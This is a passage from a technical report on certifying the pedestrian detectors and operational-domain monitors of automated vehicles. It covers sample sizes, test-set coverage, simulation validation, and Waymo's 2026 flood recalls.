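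This is encouraging for anyone who wants to certify a detector by its scores, but the experiment made a high correlation likely. Half of the detectors had trained for only half as long as the others, so the detectors probably differed more in quality than the candidates a carmaker would choose between. The researchers also calculated the scores on the same drives in which the collisions happened, whereas a certification test set comes from other drives. They used only one planner, as they acknowledge. A correlation can also only show which of two detectors is likely to lead to better driving. Estimating the number of collisions from a miss rate still requires the encounter rate and the share of misses that end in harm.

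### When there is no detector to score

Some end-to-end models draw boxes around pedestrians as well as planning a path, but the path may not depend on the boxes, so scoring the boxes proves little about the driving. Instead of limiting missed pedestrians, the team has to set a target for the car's behaviour, for example that it stops or steers clear in 9,999 of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. Such a target is closer to what matters, and a badly drawn box no longer counts as an error. But when the car fails to slow down for a child, the team can't easily tell whether the network failed to recognise her or recognised her and planned badly.

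Open-loop testing takes the fewest resources of any way to score a planned path. The model plans a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and the test compares that path with what the human driver did. The car never follows the model's plan. In closed-loop testing, a simulator carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model.

The two often give different results. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for seven driving models in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* and found no reliable relationship between the models' distance from the human path and their closed-loop driving scores. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a small network reached top open-loop scores using only the car's own speed and acceleration, so it could not have detected a child.

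Newer open-loop tests check the planned path for collisions, for leaving the road and for progress along the route. Wang and colleagues found that the combined score from one such test, NAVSIM, put eight models in nearly the same order as closed-loop driving did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Progress was the best single predictor at 0.83. The collision component reached only 0.45, partly because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on it. The model with the best collision score came third in the open-loop test and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the version of the closed-loop test behind these scores counts slow driving separately.

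The closed-loop score is a poor measure of safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.70 for running a red light. Running two red lights therefore lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian. For certification, the number of pedestrians hit would be far more useful than the score.

*iPad* (2025), which introduces an end-to-end model of that name, reports that among 20 versions of the model saved at different points in training, those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. The researchers suspect the cause is that the recorded traffic does not react to the car. If the model brakes for the child a second earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind drives into it, and the test may count a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

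The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons for the disagreement. Open-loop tests keep returning the model to situations a human driver got into, and often penalise a path that differs from the human's but is equally safe. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on the software that turns a path into steering and braking. The survey recommends using at least one test on real recordings and one in which the traffic reacts.

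The formula for the number of tests applies to end-to-end models too, but each test takes more computing time. In the experiment by Schreier and colleagues, scoring a detector took about four minutes, while driving the 36 routes, about 54 kilometres in total, took three days on one graphics card. At one pedestrian encounter per kilometre, 30,000 encounters would take that card more than four years. A developer can spread the work over hundreds of cards, but has to repeat it for each new version of the model.

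## When is a test set comprehensive?

Thirty thousand encounters without a miss support a miss-rate limit of 1 in 10,000 only for traffic like that in the test. Assessors therefore want a comprehensive test set, but people use "comprehensive" to mean either representative or covering. A representative set contains each condition about as often as customers will meet it, so the miss rate on the set estimates the miss rate on the road. A covering set contains every relevant condition, however rare, so testing on it can reveal which conditions the detector can't handle.

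Suppose children on sledges make up 1 in 20,000 encounters, and the detector misses all of them. It can still meet a limit of one miss per 10,000 encounters, because sledges add only half a miss. A representative test may not reveal the problem either, since its 30,000 encounters include 1.5 sledges on average, with a 22% chance of none. To measure how well the detector handles sledges, a team has to film them deliberately.

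The overall miss rate on a covering set does not estimate the miss rate in any real city unless the team weights each slice by how often it occurs there, as in O'Brien's formula.

The weights come from driving records. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) searches recordings for combinations of tags, such as "braking" and "leading vehicle", and counts how often each combination occurs per hour. Rare slices have small counts, so their estimated frequencies are imprecise. If the team finds 4 encounters with children at dusk in 2,000 hours of driving, the long-run average for that much driving could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that when a frequency and a failure rate are each known with 95% confidence,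 their product is guaranteed only 90% confidence. Topan and colleagues recommend checking the assumed traffic against customers' driving logs after the car goes on sale, which is sensible but too late for the first certificate.

### Six hundred slices

To build a covering set, the team chooses the factors that matter, lists the values of each, and treats every combination as a slice. Five kinds of weather, four light levels, six road types and five groups of pedestrians make 600 slices. The sample-size formula gives 299 encounters without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate in one slice is below 1%, so the whole set needs 179,400 encounters.

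The covering set's 179,400 encounters put only a loose limit on the overall miss rate. If the team had drawn the same number of encounters in proportion to real traffic and seen no misses, it would have shown an overall miss rate below about 1 in 60,000. With the covering set, suppose adults on dry city streets by day account for 20% of real encounters. The 299 tests in that slice cannot rule out a miss rate of 1% there, so the overall rate could be 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

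Even a good detector will fail this test. One that misses 1 in 10,000 encounters in every slice, a hundredth of the limit, would miss about 18 of the 179,400 encounters and fail in about 18 slices. So the team has to decide in advance to allow a miss or two per slice, which requires a larger test set.

| Misses allowed per slice | Encounters per slice | Total | Chance that a detector missing 1 in 10,000 passes every slice |
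|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 179,400 | about 1 in 60 million |
| 1 | 473 | 283,800 | 52% |
| 2 | 628 | 376,800 | 98% |

More detail quickly makes the number of slices unmanageable. Splitting 600 slices by three levels of visibility produces 1,800. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) points out that n independent yes-or-no features produce 2ⁿ scenario classes, so 20 features give more than a million. Arranging the features in a tree removes impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a one-lane road.

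A coverage percentage depends heavily on the chosen features. In an example from *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, three features make eight classes, and a recording that contains one of them has a coverage of 12.5%. If the team dropped two of the features, leaving two classes, the same recording would have a coverage of 50%. An assessor should therefore read the list of features before the percentage. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a document on turning scenarios into test cases, describes ways to judge test cases by frequency, criticality, complexity and how much of the operational domain they cover.

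### Testing pairs of conditions

Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from different factors, such as rain and a child, occur together in at least one test. Borg and colleagues chose SMIRK's 25 scenarios this way. The four factors above have 149 such pairs, and each test contains six of them. Thirty well-chosen combinations include them all. Fewer would not be enough, because six road types and five kinds of weather make 30 pairs, and each test can include only one of those. At 299 encounters per combination, the test needs 8,970 encounters, a twentieth of the number needed for the full set.

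The smaller test plan can miss failures that depend on three or more conditions. Suppose the detector recognizes children in rain, children at dusk and other pedestrians in rain at dusk, but not children in rain at dusk. Weather, light and pedestrian group have 100 combinations, and 30 tests cover at most 30 of them, so the plan probably omits this one. The 299 encounters with children in rain may all take place at noon on the same type of road.

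Pairwise testing comes from conventional software, where a bug often depends on one or two settings and appears whenever those settings are used. Detectors fail less predictably. A detector that misses 1 child in 50 in some slice will usually pass a single test from that slice.

### Testing the riskiest slices first

A team with limited resources can also focus on the slices that look most dangerous. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) gives a slice more weight if a miss would be severe, if the condition is common or hard to detect, and if a good average might lead people to trust the detector too much there. A language model suggested the slices, and a manual review kept those that simple image measurements and a detector could identify. The method then picked the 200 highest-scoring frames from 1,000 frames of a public driving dataset. Of these, 98.5% showed a missed pedestrian in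 a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of 200 random frames.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. The measure counts misses only in frames that belong to a risky slice. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames did, so random selection could reach at most about 37% on average. The detector also missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample, so almost any frame with people in it would contain a failure. Hüger presents the experiment as a proof of concept and warns against reading the figure as a measure of general performance.

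The 1,000 frames included only two night scenes. The method picked both, but no selection rule could have found a third. The method also used the detector's own boxes to build the slices for small and half-hidden pedestrians. A frame in which the detector found no pedestrians could not enter those slices, even if it contained the kind of miss the team was looking for.

### Weak slices behind good averages

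Children are the best-documented slice of test data on which pedestrian detectors perform poorly. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled the age and gender of pedestrians in four street datasets and ran eight published detectors on them. One detector, Faster R-CNN, missed 5.24% of adults and 26.06% of children. But only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label were children, so its overall miss rate was about 5.9%. Leaving the children out would have lowered that rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

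| Miss rate | Adults, day | Children, day | Adults, night | Children, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.50% | 25.00% | 7.34% | 33.80% |
| YOLOX | 10.80% | 40.77% | 17.81% | 54.93% |
| PRNet | 34.80% | 56.92% | 72.60% | 92.96% |
| Average of all eight | 18.80% | 41.25% | 37.72% | 63.20% |

The last column is based on few cases. The percentages imply that the night images contained 71 children and that Faster R-CNN missed 24 of them, so its true miss rate for children at night could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 45%. The difference from adults is still far too large to be due to chance.

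These are research detectors, and a carmaker's may do better. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that each of the 24 best methods it tested missed children more often than adults. It suggests that children are rare in the training images, partly because they are at school when the recording cars drive, and that they are harder to detect because they are small and move in more varied ways. Li and colleagues also point to size. The remedy depends on the cause, since a sharper camera would help with small pedestrians and more training images would help with rare ones.

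Some weak slices appear only when two conditions combine. On average, the eight detectors missed 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women by day, but 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women at night. A comparison by gender alone gave a gap of 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

The child between the parked cars belongs to another weak slice, because the cars hide her legs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari et al., 2025) compares detection results for 194,909 pedestrians by posture and by which joints were visible. The best detector missed 5.63% of all pedestrians at a confidence threshold of 0.25. Its miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden than when it was visible. For the left eye, the difference was only 2.1 points. The detectors also tended to miss people seen from the side, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road.

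These researchers all knew which groups they wanted to compare, but other tools search for weak slices automatically. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes one, HiBug2, that uses a vision-language model to write descriptive tags for each object and then looks for combinations of tags that go with errors. Such a search will always find a slice that looks weak. If a detector's true miss rate for pedestrians were exactly 1% in each of the 600 slices, and each slice had 299 encounters, the worst slice would typically show 9 or 10 misses, more than 3%, by chance. The team has to confirm a suspicious slice on new recordings before it concludes that the detector has a problem there.

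### Conditions that nobody listed

No slice can include a condition that nobody has thought of. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) labels known hazardous scenarios "Area 2" and unknown hazardous ones "Area 3". The scenario of a child between parked cars at dusk moves from Area 3 to Area 2 once somebody identifies the danger. A scenario with a pedestrian in an inflatable dinosaur costume may stay in Area 3 until a test car encounters one.

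Known and unknown scenarios call for different evidence. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* summarises the aim as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low chance of meeting unknown unsafe ones. A team can test the known scenarios one by one. For the unknown ones, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and long-term fleet testing, according to Betschinske and colleagues. They reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation and scenario tests, and concluded that none could fully replace it. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but it is hard to see how a simulator could produce a situation that nobody had put into it or recorded.

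Statistics can help to estimate how much is still missing. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this probability the missing mass and compares the problem to drawing coloured balls from an urn. In the form given by *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015), the estimate is

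P₀ = E₁ / n

where E₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. Types seen only once were nearly missed, so if there are many of them, there are probably others that the sample did miss.

Suppose 30,000 representative encounters include 12 types of pedestrian that appear only once each. The chance that the next encounter brings a new type is then about 12 in 30,000, or 1 in 2,500. If the detector missed every new type, those misses alone would raise the miss rate to four times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The sample could contain at most 3 types that appear only once before this risk exceeded the limit.

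The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts pedestrians. If the only types are "adult" and "child", the team will soon have seen both many times, and the estimate falls to zero. If every coat colour counts as a separate type, the estimate becomes very large. Annotators also have to recognise new types. If they label the person in the dinosaur costume "adult", her type is not counted. The formula also assumes that the encounters are representative, so a team can't apply it to a covering set for which it deliberately collected rare cases.

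*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to conditions that appear too rarely in the data to support a reliable result. This is closer to what an assessor needs, because one sledge in the test set is very little evidence of how the model handles sledges in general.

A related calculation gives the amount of data needed to see every category above a chosen frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this like working out how many random stickers someone must buy to complete an album. For a category that occurs in 1 in 10,000 encounters, about 30,000 encounters give a 95% chance of seeing it. With 600 categories this rare, it takes about 94,000 encounters to have the same chance of seeing them all. Many would still appear only a few times, far short of the 299 encounters per slice.

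### Simulation and the replay of real drives

Simulation can supply the missing encounters. Topan and colleagues mostly start from a recorded drive and alter it, for example by changing the car's speed, changing when another road user appears, or adding a vehicle that blocks the view. Another tool adds rain, snow or wildfire smoke. They take ideas for rare scenarios from research literature and national crash databases, and use unaltered recordings to keep the statistics tied to real traffic. Simulation therefore mainly helps with coverage, because the number of times a scenario is simulated doesn't show how often it occurs on the road.

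Topan and colleagues measure the simulator's error by rerunning recorded drives in simulation with the same vehicle, software version and sensor inputs. If the car braked for a pedestrian at 22 metres on the road but at 17 metres in the simulator, the difference comes from the simulator. They track these differences separately for each safety claim, because a simulator may reproduce distances well but headlight glare badly.

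This check works only for scenes recorded on a real drive. Once the team adds a parked van to a scene, no recording can show what the detector would have done. The closest substitute is to stage some of the altered scenes on a test track, with a dummy and a real van, and compare the detector's results there with its results in simulation.

### What Sim2Val can save

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use replayed drives to get more out of a small number of real tests. Suppose the simulated versions of a team's real drives turn out easier than a much larger set of simulated drives. The team's real drives were then probably easier than usual too, so it can correct the real average accordingly. The estimate is

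average of (F − βG) over the real drives + average of βG over the extra simulated drives

where F is the result on the road, G is the result of the same drive in simulation, and β sets the strength of the correction. The better G predicts F, the more precise the estimate becomes.

In the main test, the researchers used 138 real drives through intersections with matching simulations, plus 781 simulation-only drives. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle. The correlation between road and simulator was 0.995, and the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives. On curvy roads, the reduction for the same measure was 69.5%.

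These savings depend on an excellent simulator, in this case an internal one that outsiders can't examine. With a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the method gained almost nothing. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62 and cut the variance by about 6%. Luo and colleagues write that the same improvement would otherwise have required 38% more real tests, but since variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, about 6% more would have been enough. The 38% figure seems to leave out the runs used to train the correction.

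The larger limitation for certification is that Sim2Val estimates averages. The average distance to other vehicles varies from drive to drive, and the method can use that variation, but missed pedestrians are too rare to provide it. If none of the 138 real drives contains a miss, F is zero for every drive, so the calculated β is also zero and the simulator adds no information. Luo and colleagues say that rare failures need other methods. They also assume that the test drives are a random sample of real traffic, although teams often collect interesting or dangerous scenes on purpose.

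### An ISO document on trustworthy simulation

According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (November 2026), ISO has issued ISO/PAS 34506:2026 on the qualification of virtual test environments, which gives assessors their first internationally agreed way to judge whether a simulator is good enough. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work. The document covers how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how people use it. Assessors need to consider use because a simulator with accurate braking physics may still be useless for testing how a camera sees a child at dusk.

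Manufacturers can use the qualification to support their evidence for type approval under UN Regulation No. 185, which requires them to show that their test environments are credible, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the document, told Highways News that he hopes it will develop further to cover the latest simulation methods. This suggests that the document may not yet fully cover simulators that use neural networks to reconstruct scenes, which both NVIDIA's framework and Sim2Val's driving results depend on.

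### How a test set wears out

Even without leakage between the training and test images, a test set loses value each time developers learn from it. Suppose a detector misses 3 of 30,000 encounters. The team studies the three scenes, collects similar ones, and retrains the network, and the next version misses none. This version passes the test for a miss rate limit of 1 in 10,000, but its miss rate on the road may hardly have changed, because the road has many other difficult scenes that are not in the test set.

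Extending a failed test causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a team plans 30,000 hours, continues to 47,000 after one failure, and continues to 63,000 after a second. A system that fails once in 10,000 hours would pass each of these tests on its own only 5% of the time. With all three chances, it passes 9.4% of the time. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions for this reason. A failure ends the test they derive from ISO 21448, and the developer may have to change the system before starting another. They list sequential testing, which sets the stopping rules in advance, as a ready-to-use alternative.

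The hidden verification set that Hawkins and colleagues require can be reused more times if the developers learn only whether they passed. The assessor can then calculate in advance how much larger the set must be to allow for reuse. If the team may try up to ten versions, each attempt can have at most a 0.5% chance of passing a detector that misses too often, so that the chance across all ten stays within 5%. For a limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters, a version must then handle about 53,000 encounters without a miss, instead of 30,000 for a single attempt. Ten fresh sets of 30,000 would take far more recording and still give a detector exactly at the limit a 40% chance of passing at least once.

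Developers need to see what a detector missed in order to repair it, so they need a second set, the development set, which they can examine as often as they like but cannot use as evidence for the certificate. If the assessor has to show them images from the hidden set because of a serious failure, the assessor should move those images to the development set and replace them with new recordings from the same slices.

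## How is it checked that the vehicle stays within its operating domain?

A detector that passed its tests on city streets in rain may still miss half the pedestrians in a snowstorm. The developer therefore has to ensure that the car drives itself only within its operational design domain (ODD). Before release, an assessor checks that the model meets its target right up to the edges of the domain. On the road, the assessor checks that the car detects when it is leaving the domain and reaches a safe state in time.

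### A domain definition for the pedestrian detector

The 2023 standard ISO 34503 gives developers a common list of three groups of things to specify. Scenery includes the area, the type of road, its surface, junctions and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light, and airborne particles such as smoke. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. A short definition for the car with the pedestrian detector might look like this, with invented limits.

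| Group | Attribute | Limit | How the car can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Area | Mapped streets of one city, no motorways | Measures its position |
| Scenery | Road surface | Dry or wet; no snow, ice or water deeper than 5 cm | Infers it from camera and lidar |
| Scenery | Roadworks | None that close a lane | Infers them from cones and signs |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour, averaged over 5 minutes | Measures it |
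| Environment | Light | Daylight, dusk, and night with street lighting | Measures brightness |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed | Up to 50 km/h | Measures it |
| Dynamic elements | Pedestrians | Any age, clothing or posture | Has to detect them first |

Words such as "heavy rain" are too vague for checking whether a vehicle is within its operating domain. According to the Miami Herald, the robotaxi company Waymo says its cars can handle heavy rain, but may pause service in intense rain or when flash floods are possible. An assessor can't test the boundary between heavy and intense rain without a figure in millimetres per hour.

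The averaging time also affects whether rainfall is within the limit. On 18 November 2026, 58.7 mm of rain fell on central San Francisco and flooded its streets (Infobae, *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados*, 2026). Averaged over 24 hours, that is 2.4 mm per hour, well within the limit in the table.

The definition also needs a default for conditions it doesn't list. If these count as inside the domain, the car may drive through a street festival because nobody thought to exclude festivals. Counting them as outside is safer, but the car then has to recognise anything new and stop for it.

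A developer might exclude difficult cases from the domain to meet the performance target, but an exclusion only works if the car can tell when it applies. The car can use a light sensor to enforce a ban on driving at dusk, or a map to enforce a ban on streets near schools. It could not enforce an exclusion of children at dusk, because it would have to detect the child to know that it had left the domain.

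### Limits the car has to infer

Checking speed and position means comparing a measurement with a written limit, and the measurement error is known. Rain is a little harder to check, because a windscreen sensor only measures the rain where the car already is. Waymo (2022) described combining weather observations from its vehicles into local maps that show where conditions are getting worse, so one car can use what another has observed.

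No sensor directly measures whether a road is passable. A puddle 3 cm deep and a flood 50 cm deep can look the same from above, so the car has to estimate the depth from clues such as how much of the kerb or of another car's wheels is visible. Roadworks pose a similar problem. In June 2026 Waymo told the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that a defect could let its cars enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the car might fail to recognise the zone, wrongly give priority to avoiding some other hazard, or do both.

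In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways after incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving in every state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The order in effect replaced a limit the cars had to infer with one they can check on a map, but it also kept them off many roads where nothing was wrong.

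Developers often choose to make the same exchange by using a measurable quantity as a stand-in. For example, they can use a flood warning from the weather service in place of detecting water on the road. The car then stays parked even though many streets are dry, and it gets no warning if the water comes from a burst main.

### Testing up to the edges

Ordinary recordings contain little driving near the edges of the domain. If the limit is 10 mm of rain per hour, most rainy drives will be in much lighter rain, so the team has to collect or stage drives near the limit. It also has to test combinations in which several attributes reach their limits together, such as driving at 50 km/h at dusk in 10 mm of rain per hour. Covering the interior of the domain is part of designing the test set.

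The tests should extend past the edge of the operating domain because no monitor reacts instantly. Suppose the limit is 10 mm of rain per hour and the rain increases by 1 mm per hour every minute. A five-minute average lags by 2.5 mm per hour, so the monitor reacts when the true value is 12.5. If the car needs another three minutes to find a place to park, the rain reaches 15.5 mm per hour while it is still driving. The team therefore needs evidence that the detector works in rain of about 16 mm per hour, or it has to set the monitor to react earlier.

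Hawkins's stop-sign detector maintained its score in artificial haze up to a level of 0.5, but no car on the road can measure haze on that scale. Someone has to work out how many metres of visibility that level corresponds to before it can become a limit in the domain definition.

### How much time the car has

Engineers call the safe state a minimal risk condition, and for most cars it means a stop, preferably at the roadside. How quickly the car has to reach it depends on why the car is leaving its operating domain. The car has many minutes to finish its trip when dusk approaches, but only seconds to stop for a flooded road. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 62 metres from 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). Braking hard roughly halves these distances on a dry road, but the road leading into floodwater is usually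 wet.

An assessor can test this by making the car leave its operating domain on a test track. Testers spray water onto the camera, lay out a shallow pool or switch off a sensor, then record when the monitor reacts and where the car stops. The stopping place matters because a car that stops in the middle of a junction could block an ambulance, even if it stopped as programmed.

### How monitors detect an exit

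A rule-based monitor compares measurements with the limits in the domain definition. It is ordinary code, so an assessor can trace every rule to a line of the definition and use the established software checks. Engineers usually set a stricter limit for re-entering the domain than for leaving it, for example 8 mm of rain instead of 10, so that the car doesn't repeatedly leave and re-enter it during a shower. The monitor can only enforce limits that somebody has listed, on conditions that the car can measure.

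The check also depends on accurate sensor data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists faults that can make a car's data differ from its training data, including a blurred camera, a worn mount that vibrates, and a program that mistakes Celsius for Fahrenheit. The reverse mistake could disable a rule about ice, because the monitor would read 28 °F (about −2 °C) as 28 °C. Sensor-health checks look for such faults, for instance by comparing the sharpness of the image with its usual value or checking that the edges of objects line up in the camera and lidar data. These checks don't detect floods, because a healthy camera takes a sharp picture of a flooded road.

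Another approach uses the model's uncertainty. The simplest measure is the detector's confidence score. Another is to train five networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning, which takes about five times the computation. If the detector gives a child a score of 0.30, either measure may help, because that score is unusually high for empty road. If the child scores 0.01 and all five networks agree, the uncertainty is low and only an independent sensor could still find her. Neural networks can also give high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

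Out-of-distribution detectors address that weakness by comparing the input with the training data. Some measure how far the network's internal values for an image are from its values for the training images. Others try to reconstruct the image and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

### SMIRK's input monitor

SMIRK, the simulated braking system by Borg and colleagues, uses an autoencoder as its monitor. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. It has learned to rebuild only images like those in the training data, so it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. When the detector reports a pedestrian, the monitor rebuilds the part of the image inside the detector's bounding box and compares the result with the original. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the monitor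 rejects the detection.

In the tests described earlier, the monitor removed about 93% of the detector's false positives within 80 metres, but it also rejected about 3% of the pedestrians the detector had correctly found within 50 metres. Because the test images contained far more pedestrians than false positives, the monitor removed roughly 400 false positives and about 2,760 correct detections.

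Those figures measure how well the monitor distinguishes pedestrians from other objects in clear daylight, the only conditions SMIRK was built for. They do not include a detection rate for fog, snow or water. Robotaxi operators have far more driving data but do not appear to publish detection or false-alarm rates for their monitors.

When the monitor raises an alarm, SMIRK can only cancel a braking command, not start one, so the monitor does not protect a child whom the detector missed. Cancelling makes sense in a car with an attentive driver, where ghost braking is the main worry. A driverless car, however, should normally slow down for an unfamiliar object in the road.

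### False alarms add up

A lower threshold catches more real exits from the operating domain but also raises more false alarms. A monitor that checks 10 camera images per second checks 36,000 an hour, so if it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring an alarm in several consecutive images reduces false alarms, though by less than it would if the errors were independent.

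Suppose the team gets the rate down to one false alarm in 10 hours, while real exits happen once in 100 hours. Ten of every eleven alarms are still false. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would make 1,000 unnecessary stops a day, some of them in awkward places. A developer under pressure to reduce these stops can raise the threshold, but then more real exits go undetected. An assessor should therefore measure both the false alarm rate and the detection rate at the threshold the car will use, and check the threshold again after every update.

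### Unusual images and dangerous ones

The construction worker in SMIRK's tests shows that an unusual image is not necessarily dangerous. He was a pedestrian on a country road in daylight, well within SMIRK's domain. The detector nearly always found him, and only the check for unusual inputs put him at risk.

An image that resembles the training data can be more dangerous than an unusual one. For example, a city car often encounters streets with parked cars at dusk. If a child 40 pixels high and 15 pixels wide appears in such a scene, she covers 600 of the roughly 2 million pixels in a full HD frame, or 0.03%, and a monitor that evaluates the whole image will hardly register the change. Floodwater can likewise resemble a wet road, which is common in the training data.

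Hodge and colleagues explain the mismatch by separating the domain from what the model has learned about it. Their example is a detector built to recognise European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The network may also fail to learn a sign that is in the data, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

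A monitor that compares inputs with the training data has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign and may flag the rare one. It is unlikely to flag the sign that the network failed to learn, because that sign is in the training data. Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" broadly enough to include all three, so an assessor who reads that a car has an out-of-distribution detector should find out which of the three it can detect.

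Some shifts show up only across many images. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become common, but the correct label for a child is the same. A single dark image is not enough to show that the distribution has changed. An operator can look for such trends across the fleet to decide when to retrain the model, but this is too slow to stop a car in front of a child.

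### From missed exits to harm

A safety case needs to combine these rates into a rate of harm. Suppose a car leaves its domain once in 100 hours, the monitor detects 99% of exits, and 1% of the undetected ones cause harm. The rate is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per hour

or one harmful event in a million hours. If the monitor detects only 90% of exits, it becomes one in 100,000 hours.

The calculation leaves out the exits that the monitor detects. If 1 in 1,000 of those still ends in harm, because the car stops too late or in a bad place, they add 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.001, or about 10 harmful events per million hours. That is ten times as many as the undetected exits cause, so for this imaginary car, improving how it stops would do more good than improving the monitor.

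An average detection rate can also hide a kind of exit that the monitor often misses. Suppose 2% of exits are flooded roads, the monitor detects only half of them, and 1 in 10 of those it misses causes harm. At 0.01 exits per hour, floods alone then cause 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00001 harmful events per hour, again 10 per million hours, although the monitor's overall detection rate could still be 98%. Floods also break the assumption that exits happen independently, because one storm can affect every car in a city on the same morning.

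By the sample-size formula, a team needs 299 exits from the operating domain without a miss to show a 99% detection rate with 95% confidence. At one exit per 100 hours, that takes 29,900 hours of driving. Staged exits are quicker to collect, but the testers choose them and may leave out the kinds that the monitor handles worst.

### Waymo's cars on flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo had ended up in high water in the city on 4 April.

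According to the recall report, the defect is that the car may slow but not stop when it detects a potentially untraversable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The perception software therefore worked at least in part on 20 April. The failure was in the response, so a better out-of-distribution detector would not necessarily have helped.

The recall report does not reproduce the "approved scope of operation", Waymo's term for the domain definition, that applied that day. The scope evidently allowed driving on that road in that weather, because Waymo changed it within hours to exclude "additional operating conditions that present an elevated risk" of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. An outsider can't tell whether the scope already excluded flooded roads and the car failed to obey it, or whether nobody had excluded them. An assessor would treat these as different failures with different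 remedies.

Waymo's interim remedy kept cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding, through weather-related controls and new maps. Waymo applied it to all 3,791 affected vehicles on the same day. Its safety board decided on a recall on 24 April. The report describes no change to what a car does once it meets water. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied the final remedy and required an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has filed one since.

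The interim remedy, which relied on a proxy for water on the road, failed its first well-documented test a month after Waymo introduced it. On 20 May, a sudden downpour flooded Atlanta, and an empty Waymo got stuck in the water. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports Waymo's explanation that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any warning and before the company's own triggers could take effect.

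The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) includes a journalist's account of her trip in another Waymo that day. The car first got stuck in a flooded church car park when it tried to reach a safe state by pulling over. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through. This is one passenger's account, but driving in at normal speed suggests that the car had not detected the water at all, unlike the car in San Antonio. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to flooding from a cause such as a burst water main.

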